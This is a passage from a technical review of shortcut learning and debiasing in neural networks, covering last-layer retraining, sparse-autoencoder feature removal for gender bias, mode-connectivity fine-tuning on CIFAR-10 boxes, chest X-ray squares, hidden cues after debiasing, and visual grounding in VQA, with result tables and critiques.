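| Group | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| Landbird on water | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Landbird on land | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |

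They then used class activation maps to see which parts of an image supported the answer. The last layer of neurons in these networks keeps a map of where in the image each neuron responds. A class activation map adds these maps together, multiplied by the weights:

map(location) = Σ_i w_i · a_i(location),

where a_i is the response of neuron i and w_i is its weight in the last layer. Since retraining changes only the weights, any difference between the two maps for an image comes from how the models combine the same neurons.

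The published maps show three benign lesions with patches. The standard model classified every image in this group correctly, so the 95.8 percent that the retrained model got right are examples both models got right. In one of the three, retraining moved the focus from the patch to the lesion. In the other two, the lesion gained importance but the patch still contributed.

Retraining set 96 percent of the weights to zero for skin lesions and 65 percent for Waterbirds. Many neurons whose weights were set to zero responded to patches or image edges, and some that kept a large weight responded only to lesions. But Le and colleagues also found neurons with large weights that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images that had one.

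If such a neuron's value is core + cue, any weight the last layer puts on it scales both signals, so the layer can cancel the cue only by also using another neuron. For example, if a second neuron equals the cue, weights of 3 on the first and −3 on the second leave three times the core feature. Whether real networks contain the neurons needed for this depends on how they were trained.

This is evidence that a retrained model can still rely somewhat on the cue in examples both models get right, but three images are too few to tell how often this happens. Le and colleagues acknowledge that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the findings on skin lesions may not apply to other datasets.

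The standard model classified malignant lesions about equally well without a patch (64.4 percent) and with a pasted one (65.0 percent). Its accuracy should have dropped with the patch if it treated patches as a strong sign that a lesion is benign. After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch for both classes, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 for benign ones. This may be because the new last layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. That difference would have been a reliable cue, since the balanced data contained 60 malignant images with pasted patches and 60 benign images with real ones. Comparing the retrained model's scores on the same malignant lesions with and without the pasted patch would test this explanation.

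### Removing gender features from a profession classifier

Probes and last-layer retraining both train a new classifier on a representation, so they measure what information is available to that classifier. To find out what the network's own answer depends on, researchers can change the representation while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this with a classifier whose training data gave no way to separate the cue from the task.

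Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on representations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell whether a short professional biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every example right using gender or profession alone. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

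Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to remove gender and nothing else. Marks and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a representation x as a sum of features of which only a few are active at once:

x = Σ_i f_i · v_i + b + ε.

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, v_i is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the part of the representation that the autoencoder fails to capture. There are 64 times as many possible features as numbers in the representation, so each feature can be more specific than a neuron. Human raters scored the interpretability of the most influential features in this task at 81.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons.

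To measure how much the classifier uses a feature, they estimated the effect of setting it to zero:

effect of feature i = loss with f_i set to 0 − loss with f_i unchanged,

where the loss is the standard cross-entropy. A feature can be strongly active and still have no effect if nothing later in the network depends on it. In the two-feature example, if a logistic function turns the score into a probability, removing the cue from (1, 1) raises the ordinary model's loss by 0.30 and the debiased model's by 0.01. The two models' use of the cue differs by a factor of more than 20, although a probe would find it equally easily in both and neither answer changes.

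Calculating the effects exactly would require a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimated them with a version of integrated gradients. They found 67 features with a large effect on the classifier. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and looked at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. One of these was active on words associated with women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept the rest, including one that responded to "nurse" and "RN". Then they set the 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on the balanced set.

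In the next table, the gender column is the percentage of predictions that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. It should be close to 50 percent if predictions don't depend on gender. The last two columns follow from the profession and gender columns. If a is accuracy when gender points to the right profession and c is accuracy when it points to the wrong one, the profession column is (a + c)/2 and the gender column is (a + 100 − c)/2.

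| Classifier, percent | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Gender points to the right profession | Gender points to the wrong profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| 55 features removed, last layer retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

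The original classifier relied so heavily on gender that it was wrong about three quarters of the time when gender pointed to the wrong profession. Where gender pointed to the right profession, it was right on 99.3 percent of biographies and the edited classifier on 92.5 percent, so both must have been right on at least 91.8 percent. The edited classifier reached nearly all the same correct answers without the 55 features, so for most of these biographies, enough other evidence was already available to identify the profession.

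Marks and colleagues found the 67 features using only training examples in which gender and profession agree. Accuracy on such examples can't show which of the two a model uses. The retrained last layer also learned only from these examples, and it generalised well because most of the gender information was no longer available to it.

For comparison, they used the balanced test data to choose the 55 features that most helped the classifier predict gender. Removing these gave the same profession accuracy as removing the features people had chosen, 88.5 percent, but a lower worst-group accuracy, 62.9 percent instead of 76.0. Choosing features by human judgement of their meaning therefore worked at least as well as choosing them with labels that separated gender from profession. When they used the labels to choose 55 neurons instead of features, profession accuracy reached only 75.5 percent.

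Removing a set of features doesn't remove all the gender information from a network. The autoencoders missed 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the representations, and that part may contain some gender information. Estimating effects one feature at a time can also miss redundant features, just as deleting one word at a time can miss the effect of two negations.

The debiasing here also deletes evidence directly, so a change in evidence is expected. Product of experts changes evidence only indirectly, through the loss, and the effect could be smaller or different. Applying the same measurement to an ordinary BERT and one trained with product of experts would be harder, because each has its own representations. Comparing the effects feature by feature would require a set of features shared by both models.

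### Later tests of feature removal

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the biography task is too simple to properly test SHIFT, the procedure from Marks and colleagues. Ten of the 55 features come from the embeddings, where the network has looked up each token but not yet combined it with others. Removing only these ten gave 85.6 percent accuracy on profession and 72.3 percent in the worst group. Removing the other 45 gave 84 percent and 58.5 percent.

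An even simpler method, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training, worked better without an autoencoder. With an early layer of the network, it gave 93.7 percent accuracy and 89.2 percent in the worst group. With the layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5 percent.

The original classifier's gender evidence therefore came largely from individual words such as "she", which deleting words from the input could also have revealed. This doesn't undermine the finding that the classifier used gender, but it leaves open whether feature removal works for a cue like word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences and doesn't correspond to any particular word that could be deleted.

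*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a faster way of finding the features. On the same biographies, its accuracy on profession was similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's, and its accuracy on gender stayed close to 50 percent. It needed fewer features and much less computing time. This supports the original result, but the task is open to the same objection.

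In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) studied a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B, on tasks where using demographic information is sometimes legitimate. The model had to match names to a gender or race, professions to a gender or race, and professions to a level of education. They aimed to remove stereotypes about professions without damaging the model's ability to recognise names.

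They selected features in two ways, which correspond closely to what a network represents and what it uses. The correlation method selects features that are active when a particular demographic group appears. The attribution method selects features with a large estimated effect on the model's output. For each method, they set the top 100 features in every layer to zero.

Removing features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving name recognition. In one case, removing the features that the model used to link names with gender lowered profession bias by 6 percent and slightly improved accuracy on names. The bias measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an equal split between the groups, and a 6 percent reduction can be a small change. For example, a model would achieve it by assigning 89 percent of professions to one gender instead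 of 90 percent.

For education, selecting features by correlation worked better. Removing features selected by attribution increased the bias, measured against the education levels of real workers. A feature's effect on the output was not enough to predict whether the model would do better without it. A feature can carry both a stereotype and useful information. Removing such a feature shows that the model used it, but not which of the two it relied on.

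## Changing the cue and watching the answer

Matching features between two separately trained networks is hard, but we can give both networks the same altered input and compare how their answers change. If a new background changes one model's answer but not the other's, the two models depend on the background to different degrees. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2023) uses this idea to define similarity between models.

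### Models that ignore the same features

Lubana and colleagues assume that independent hidden variables z₁, …, z_m generate every input, for example one for an object's shape and one for its background. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value α and regenerates the input, so that the background changes while the shape stays the same. A model with parameters θ is invariant to variable i if such changes leave its average loss on a dataset D as it was:

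L(θ, D) = average over α of L(θ, D with z_i set to α).

Let I(θ) be the set of variables to which the model is invariant. Two models are mechanistically similar if

I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

Two models are similar if they ignore the same features of the input. A classifier that ignores shape and one that ignores background are dissimilar, even if they agree on the label for every ordinary photograph.

This definition is coarse because it only records whether a model is invariant to a change. It counts the two models in the earlier two-feature example as similar because both use the cue and the core feature, even though the cue supplied 75 percent of one model's score and 9 percent of the other's. The definition also averages over a dataset, so it doesn't describe any single example. Recording how far each change moves a model's score on each example solves both problems.

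### Boxes in photographs

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes and cats. Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 pixel box to the photographs, in a position that depends on the class, so a network can label a photograph correctly from the box alone. They tested networks on four versions of the test images. The last two columns give the accuracy we would expect from a network that relies entirely on one feature. Chance accuracy is 10 percent.

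| Test version | Change | Relies only on the box | Relies only on the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | None; the box matches the class | High | High |
| Cue absent | No box | Chance | High |
| Cue randomized | The box moves to a random position | Chance | High |
| Image randomized | Another photograph replaces the original behind the box | High | Chance |

In the last version, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box. Both kinds of network answer correctly in the first version, but their answers differ in the other three.

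Networks trained without boxes were equally accurate whether or not the box matched the class. Networks trained with boxes lost much of their accuracy when the box moved, and they relied on the box alone when nearly every training image had a matching box. A theoretical paper, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), derives a similar result for a simpler problem, where the cue competes with the core feature during training and eventually suppresses it. The cue always dominates if it matches the label in every example.

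### Fine-tuning on clean images

One remedy is to continue training on images without the cue. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on 47,500 images, of which 60 to 90 percent had boxes, and then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. The table gives accuracy in percent for the networks with boxes in 60 percent of the original training images. The last row is for a network trained from scratch on the 2,500 images without boxes.

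| Training | Cue absent | Cue present | Cue randomized | Image randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| New last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| Clean images only | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

The first network was right on only 17.5 percent of images with a randomly placed box. When the photograph behind the box changed, the network chose the class that went with the box 90.1 percent of the time. Its results on clean images alone would suggest that it had learned the task.

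The clean images probably failed to remove the cue because none of them contained a box, so the network never trained on an example where following the box led to an error. This may also be why last-layer retraining did much worse here than on Waterbirds, where the retraining images included every combination of bird and background.

A high learning rate removed the reliance on boxes, but it also erased much of what the network had learned, and accuracy on clean images was often poor. Fine-tuning also changed which evidence the network used when every original training image had a matching box. Such a network had learned nothing about the photographs, so it had to start using them to classify the clean images.

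Connectivity-based fine-tuning starts from an observation about the parameters. Consider the straight line between the old and new ones:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_new + t · θ_old.

After gentle fine-tuning, the loss stayed low along the whole line, and the two networks responded alike to the four test versions. When the loss rose in the middle of the line, the networks responded differently. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no low-loss line connects them, even after the neurons of one are reordered to match the other. They prove this only for a simple network with one hidden layer.

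Their method therefore adds two terms to the ordinary loss on clean images. One pushes the loss on images with boxes up towards 1 at random points along the line, which drives the new network away from the old one. The other brings the network's average representations of each class with and without boxes closer together, so that the network changes only by ignoring the box.

The resulting network had almost the same accuracy whether the box was absent, matching or misplaced, and its accuracy was near chance when the photograph changed. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. When 90 percent of the training images had a cue, the network was still right on 72.9 percent of images with a matching cue but only 28.5 percent without one.

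If the four versions come from the same test images, these accuracies also give a minimum for how often the two networks used different evidence on shared correct examples. With a matching box, the gently fine-tuned network was right on 98.7 percent of images and the connectivity-based one on 71.5 percent, so both were right on at least 70.2 percent. With a misplaced box, they scored 17.5 and 73.4 percent. So on at least 26 percent of the test images, both networks were right at first and only the connectivity-based one was right after the box moved. The two networks therefore demonstrably used different evidence on more than a third of their shared correct examples, and the true share could be much higher.

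Both added terms were needed. Without the first, the network was right on 93 percent of images with a matching box and 75.8 percent without one, so it still used the cue. Removing the second caused a problem on Dominoes, a dataset in which the cue is a picture of clothing attached to the photograph. In one setting, accuracy was 71.3 percent without the added picture and 20.1 percent with a matching one. Lubana and colleagues suggest that such a network has learned to use the cue in reverse. But a random added picture lowered accuracy almost as much, to 22.2 percent, so any added picture may have disrupted the network. Either way, its answers differed from the biased network's and still depended on an irrelevant picture.

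### A test for one shared correct example

The same interventions work on a single example. We change the cue, then the core feature, then both, and each time record the margin of the original label,

m(x) = f(x)_y − max over k ≠ y of f(x)_k,

where f(x)_y is the logit of the label y that was correct before any change. A positive margin means that the model still chooses y. The drop in the margin shows how much the model's preference for y depended on what we changed.

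For the pair about Jobs, the four versions could look like this, with the premise shortened:

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Jobs has never let this idea go. | Jobs never held onto an idea for long. | Contradiction |
| Cue changed | Jobs has never let this idea go. | Jobs soon gave up on every idea. | Contradiction |
| Core changed | Jobs dropped every idea within a week. | Jobs never held onto an idea for long. | Entailment |
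| Both changed | Jobs dropped every idea within a week. | Jobs soon gave up on every idea. | Entailment |

A model that compares the premise with the hypothesis should have a positive margin for contradiction in the first two versions and a negative one in the last two. A model that depends on "never" in the hypothesis should have a positive margin in the first and third. Rewording the hypothesis to remove "never" while keeping its meaning can therefore distinguish the two models, which the omission score of "never" cannot do.

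Any edit can change a model's margin slightly, so the drops need a baseline. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares the change in margin after each edit with the change after edits known to be irrelevant. Here, an irrelevant edit might replace "striking" with "remarkable" in the full premise. If that lowers the margin by 0.5, a drop of 0.6 after rewording the hypothesis is not evidence that the model uses "never".

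A new hypothesis may also bring in a new cue, and an automatic edit meant to replace a background may damage the object in front of it. Alavi's procedure checks for this automatically, then audits a random sample of the edits that passed. For sentence pairs, testing several rewordings of the same hypothesis would help show whether the drop comes from losing the cue or from the particular wording.

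### When the cue and the core feature are each enough

Suppose a model answers correctly if it detects either the cue or the core feature. Removing only one of them leaves the answer unchanged, as with two negation words in one hypothesis, so both look irrelevant even though the model uses both.

The next table gives the margins of five invented models on an example that all of them get right. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if removed, and each model has a margin of −1 when it detects no evidence.

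| Change | Core feature only | Cue only | Sum of the two | Either is enough | A different cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cue removed | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Core feature removed | −1 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Both removed | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

The third model adds 2.5 for each feature, and the fourth adds 5 if at least one is present. If we remove one feature at a time and record only answers, we can't tell the last three models apart, because their margins stay positive. If we also record margins, we can identify the third model, whose margin falls from 4 to 1.5 each time. To distinguish the fourth from the fifth, we have to remove both features together. This makes the fourth model wrong but doesn't affect the fifth, which depends on something else.

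On shared correct examples, where the cue and the core feature agree, a model may well be invariant to changing each one alone but not to changing both together. The "either is enough" model is an example. It contradicts a proposition by Lubana and colleagues that a model invariant to each of two interventions must be invariant to both together, which would seem to make joint changes unnecessary. Their proof applies the first invariance to inputs that the second intervention has already altered, but their definition guarantees invariance only on the original data.

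The gently fine-tuned network behaved like this on most of the CIFAR-10 test images. It was right on 98.7 percent of images with a matching box and 75.8 percent with no box, and it still answered with the box's class on 90.1 percent when the photograph changed. So on at least 64.6 percent of images, its answer must have stayed the same both when only the box was removed and when only the photograph changed.

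For these images, removal alone can't show which feature determines the network's answer when the two point to different labels. That requires a fifth test, in which the cue points to a wrong label and the core feature is unchanged. The fine-tuned network's 17.5 percent accuracy with misplaced boxes shows that the box usually determined its answer.

Two cues can hide each other in a similar way. In Alavi's simplified linear model, a core feature and several cues each add to the margin when they point to the right label and subtract from it when they don't. If the core feature is worth 5 and two cues are worth 3 each, the margin is 11 when all three point to the right label. Reversing one cue lowers it to 5 + 3 − 3 = 5, so the answer is still right, but reversing both lowers it to 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. Reversing the cues one at a time and checking only whether the answer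 changes would therefore miss both, while measuring the margin would find both, because each reversal lowers it from 11 to 5.

### Balanced and absent cues in chest X-rays

The difference between removing a cue and making it uninformative also matters in medical imaging. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained networks to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. In one experiment, they added a small square at a random position to the training images of patients with the condition and to no others.

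In the first of three test sets, squares were equally common in patients with and without the condition. The second had no squares, and the third came from a different institution. The last column of the table gives the gap in detection on the first test set, in percentage points, between patients whose X-rays had a square and those whose X-rays had none. The other columns give AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

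| Training | Squares balanced | Squares absent | Different institution | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no squares in the training data | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.737 | 1.5 |
| Standard, with squares | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 | 99.1 |
| CutMix, with squares | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.724 | 12.6 |
| Distillation, with squares | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 3.5 |

On test images without squares, the network trained with squares had an AUC of 0.704, not far below the 0.754 of the network trained without them. When squares were balanced in the test images, the first network's AUC was close to chance. It had learned something about collapsed lungs, but the squares overrode what it had learned. Testing only on clean images would have badly understated how much the network relied on the squares.

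AUC also does not show part of the problem, because it measures only whether patients with the condition receive higher scores than patients without it. A detection gap of 99.1 points means that the network detected at least 99 percent of the cases with a square and less than 1 percent of those without. Nearly all its correct detections were in X-rays with squares, and it would probably have missed most of those cases without the square. Removing the square from the same X-rays would test this directly.

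The distillation method first trains a teacher network on the fifth of the data that was set aside without squares. It then trains the main network on the X-rays with squares, adding a penalty when that network's predictions at intermediate layers differ from the teacher's. CutMix, which replaces patches of training images with patches from other images, gave nearly the same AUC as distillation on the balanced test. But its detection gap was more than three times as large, so the two networks depended on the square to different degrees.

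The squares make the cue easy to manipulate, but these test sets never alter the lung itself, so they show only whether a network uses the square, not what else it uses. A good result on X-rays from another institution is some reassurance, because a second cue would have to predict the label there too.

### Debiased models that rely on another cue

A debiased model can stop using the cue it was trained to avoid without starting to do the task. To test this, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets with controlled cues. Three used pairs of number sequences and three used English sentences. Each had a task that fully determined the label, a targeted cue that the debiasing method was set up to counter, and a hidden cue that it had no information about. The two cues varied independently of each other and of the task.

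In one dataset, the task is to tell synonyms from antonyms. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails "What the group hate most is the illness." The targeted cue replaces "hate" with "like" in some entailments and with "love" in some of the other pairs. The hidden cue is a prefix, "What we think" or "What we believe", which is the same in both sentences for entailments and different otherwise.

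Ravichander and colleagues trained ordinary BERT models and others that were debiased against the targeted cue by reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization. They measured how often each model's predictions matched the label that a cue pointed to. With two labels, a model that ignores the cue should match that label 50 percent of the time.

The ordinary BERTs matched the targeted cue in 85 to 99 percent of cases. After reweighting or product of experts, this fell to between 47 and 50 percent, so both methods appear to have fully succeeded on that cue. The next table shows the results for the hidden cue, as percentages averaged over five seeds. The last two columns give accuracy on test examples with neither cue.

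| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| Is a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13? | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
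| Logic with "and" and "or" | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Pronouns that need common sense | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 50.2 | 50.6 |

Reweighting and product of experts made predictions match the hidden cue more often on all six tasks. Ravichander and colleagues call the increase consistent, but confidence regularization made predictions match the cue less often on three tasks. Accuracy without the cues barely improved on any task and sometimes fell.

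In the pronoun task, the model trained with product of experts followed the hidden cue every time and was at chance without it. When both cues point to the right label, this debiased model and a biased model that follows the targeted cue both get the example right. They use completely different evidence, and neither identifies what the pronoun refers to. Low evidence agreement with a biased model therefore doesn't show that a debiased model's evidence is sound.

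The hidden cue may have gained influence because its weight in the model grew. It could also have gained influence with its weight unchanged, as Alavi's linear model shows. Suppose the core feature has a weight of 1, the targeted cue 3 and the hidden cue 2, and only the hidden cue points to the wrong label. The margin is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so the answer is right. Removing the targeted cue's influence changes the margin to 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer now follows the hidden cue, although that cue's weight is still 2.

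Ravichander and colleagues report predictions but not margins, so their results can't fully separate the two explanations. The results on the task of comparing sums suggest that uncovering an existing weight doesn't fully explain them. On that task, reweighting and product of experts both reduced the match with the targeted cue to 49.9 percent, but the match with the hidden cue was 90.4 percent after one method and 62.7 percent after the other.

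A second experiment used data without the hidden cue, which left the targeted cue as the only shortcut. On the task of comparing first numbers, product of experts raised accuracy on examples without the targeted cue from 86.7 to 95.2 percent. Accuracy went from 50.3 to 52.8 percent on the pronoun task and stayed at 50 percent on divisibility. Debiasing helped with a task that BERT could learn, but on the two hardest tasks it produced a model that didn't use the cue and performed near chance.

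The datasets are artificial and have at most two cues, both easy to learn, so they can't show how often debiased models switch cues on MNLI or FEVER. The same pattern appeared with DeBERTa-large, which is bigger and newer than BERT. For current language models, the closest evidence concerns social stereotypes. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten models from seven families and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as racial bias, often made another kind worse. It measured the models' preference for stereotyped statements, so it doesn't establish that they switched cues when answering correctly.

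## Correct answers and image regions in visual question answering

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, such as "What color are the cat's eyes?" Biased models rely mainly on the question. If "no" is the most common answer to yes/no questions in the training data, a model can get many of them right without using the image. Researchers call this language bias. They call an answer grounded if it depends on the part of the image that the question is about.

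The cue and the proper evidence are easier to separate in VQA than in NLI, where "never" can be both a cue and the reason for the label. The VQA cue is in the question and the evidence is in the image, so people can mark the region a model should use.

The usual out-of-distribution test is VQA-CPv2, a version of the dataset VQAv2 in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in the training set and "yes" is more common in the test set. UpDn, a widely used model from 2018, answered 84.0 percent of the training questions and 40.1 percent of the test questions correctly.

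### Training on regions that people marked

UpDn receives an image as a set of regions found by an object detector, each described by a list of numbers. Two debiasing methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, fine-tune it to be more sensitive to the regions that people marked as relevant. Both measure how sensitive answer a is to region i by adding up gradients:

S(a, i) = Σ_j ∂P(a) / ∂v_ij,

where v_ij is the j-th number describing the region and P(a) is the model's probability for the answer. HINT penalises the model when this score ranks the regions differently from people. SCR is less strict. It penalises the model if an unimportant region has a higher score for the right answer than an important one, or if the region with the highest score for the right answer has an even higher score for a wrong one.

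Like the attribution penalties for text classifiers, these methods train a model on scores that may not reflect what its answer depends on. But they raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points, and their developers attributed the gain to better visual grounding.

### Irrelevant and random regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this explanation by training both methods on the wrong regions. In one version they replaced each human importance score s with 1 − s, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important. In another they drew the scores at random. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

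| Training | VQA-CPv2, training set | VQA-CPv2, test set | VQAv2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn without region training | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, relevant regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
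| Penalty on all answers | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Training on irrelevant or random regions worked as well as training on relevant ones on the VQA-CPv2 test set, with differences of at most 0.2 points, none statistically significant. Drawing new random scores in every pass through the data made almost no difference either, so the regions didn't have to stay the same during training.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, in which the extra loss keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. The model relies less on which answers are common in training, which helps on VQA-CPv2, where the common answers change between training and test, and hurts on VQAv2, where they don't. Accuracy by question type supports this. HINT with relevant regions raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1 to 65.2 percent, but only from 47.2 to 47.5 percent on questions that are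 neither yes/no nor numerical. Yes/no questions must account for about 95 percent of its overall gain.

The last row of the table is a further test of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues dropped the region scores and penalised the model for giving any answer a score above zero, whether right or wrong:

loss = BCE(P, correct answers) + λ · BCE(P, 0),

where BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which treats each possible answer as a separate yes/no decision. With λ at 1, the loss on an example is lowest when every answer has half the score it would otherwise have, which leaves their order unchanged. The penalty therefore carries no information about the image or the right answer. Applied to only 1 percent of the training data, it still raised test accuracy to 48.9 percent.

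The control shows that a gain on VQA-CPv2 is not enough to conclude that a model has started using the marked regions, though the evidence the model uses may still have changed.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that the versions work in much the same way because they get mostly the same questions right and wrong. But unlike error consistency, this overlap is not corrected for chance. The choice of regions also appears to have had some effect. HINT trained on relevant regions and HINT trained on irrelevant ones differed in correctness on 10.3 percent of the test questions, compared with 3.1 percent for the two random versions.

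### Correct answers that are not grounded

To measure grounding directly, Shrestha and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly and checked whether the region with the highest sensitivity score was among the three that people considered most relevant. Even after training on relevant regions, HINT failed this check on 70.24 percent of its correct answers and SCR on 80.22 percent. The other versions failed more often, so training on relevant regions improved grounding by this measure without improving accuracy. With 36 regions per image, a common setting for UpDn, a region chosen at random would fail about 92 percent of the time.

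They also published questions that HINT answered correctly whether it was trained on relevant, irrelevant or random regions. Asked what a swimmer was doing, all three versions correctly answered "surfing", but the versions trained on irrelevant and random regions were not sensitive to the swimmer. When asked whether a sport was tennis or volleyball, none of the three relied on the relevant region, according to the same scores. A few chosen pictures can't show how common each pattern is.

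The gradient scores may themselves be a poor guide. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, proposed a test that changes the input instead. A model answers each question three times, with all the objects in the image, only the relevant ones and only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as grounded if

a_all = a_relevant and a_all ≠ a_irrelevant.

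They compared this test with rankings of the objects by importance to UpDn. When they ranked objects by attention, the relevant ones ranked highest far more often for grounded answers than for ungrounded ones (60.9 against 26.6 percent). With a gradient method of the kind used for HINT, the figures were 10.4 and 8.5 percent, so gradients barely separated the two groups. The 70 and 80 percent figures therefore depend heavily on the attribution method.

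The three-answer test nevertheless gives a similar result. Reich and Schultz (2024) applied it in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* to GQA, a dataset that annotates the objects relevant to each question. On ordinary test questions, UpDn was right 64.53 percent of the time, and 71 percent of its correct answers were ungrounded. On an out-of-distribution test, accuracy fell to 44.60 percent, but 67 percent of the correct answers were still ungrounded, so the harder test did little to separate grounded from ungrounded correct answers.

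This test can also underestimate grounding. A model that uses the relevant object has to guess when that object is missing, and on a yes/no question it may guess its original answer about half the time. The test then counts the answer as ungrounded. It also counts an answer as ungrounded if the relevant and irrelevant objects are each enough to produce it, even if the model uses both.

### Training that depends on the right regions

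Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) showed in *VISFIS* that region training can pass the random-region control. Their method trains a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when given only the unimportant ones, and to match its attributions to the human scores. On an out-of-distribution test of computer-generated images, it reached 43.78 percent accuracy. VISFIS with random scores reached 33.28 percent, and the best baseline without human scores, which trained on random subsets of regions, reached 39.08 percent. HINT and SCR did not beat the 39.08 percent baseline.

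Part of the drop with random scores comes from the training harming the model, since a model learns little when trained to answer from regions that don't contain the answer. The 4.7-point gain over the baseline is therefore the better estimate of how much the human scores helped.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier studies did not test region training fairly. The object detector often misses or misidentifies the object a question is about. In their GQA data, only 30 percent of the training questions had complete and correct information about every relevant object. The earlier studies also marked a detected object as relevant if it overlapped with the right place in the image, regardless of what the detector had recognised there. Matching by location alone marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, and requiring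 the content to match too reduced this to 2.6.

Reich and Schultz corrected the training data by describing each object with its name and attributes, adding relevant information the detector had missed, and marking objects by both place and content. They tested all models on ordinary detector output, but separately analyzed the roughly one quarter of questions for which that output was complete. The table gives UpDn's results, in percent, on these questions in the out-of-distribution test. Attention alignment trains the model's attention to match the marked objects.

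| Region training | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, corrected data | Grounded answers, original data | Grounded answers, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 62.54 | 12.92 | 17.35 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 64.17 | 12.31 | 18.55 |
| SCR | 56.13 | 64.34 | 12.28 | 18.09 |
| Attention alignment | 55.25 | 66.17 | 12.96 | 21.10 |
| VISFIS | 57.60 | 68.84 | 14.47 | 22.32 |

Every method improved in both accuracy and grounding with corrected data, but much of the improvement came from the better object information, which raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any region training. HINT added another 1.6 points, SCR 1.8, attention alignment 3.6 and VISFIS 6.3.

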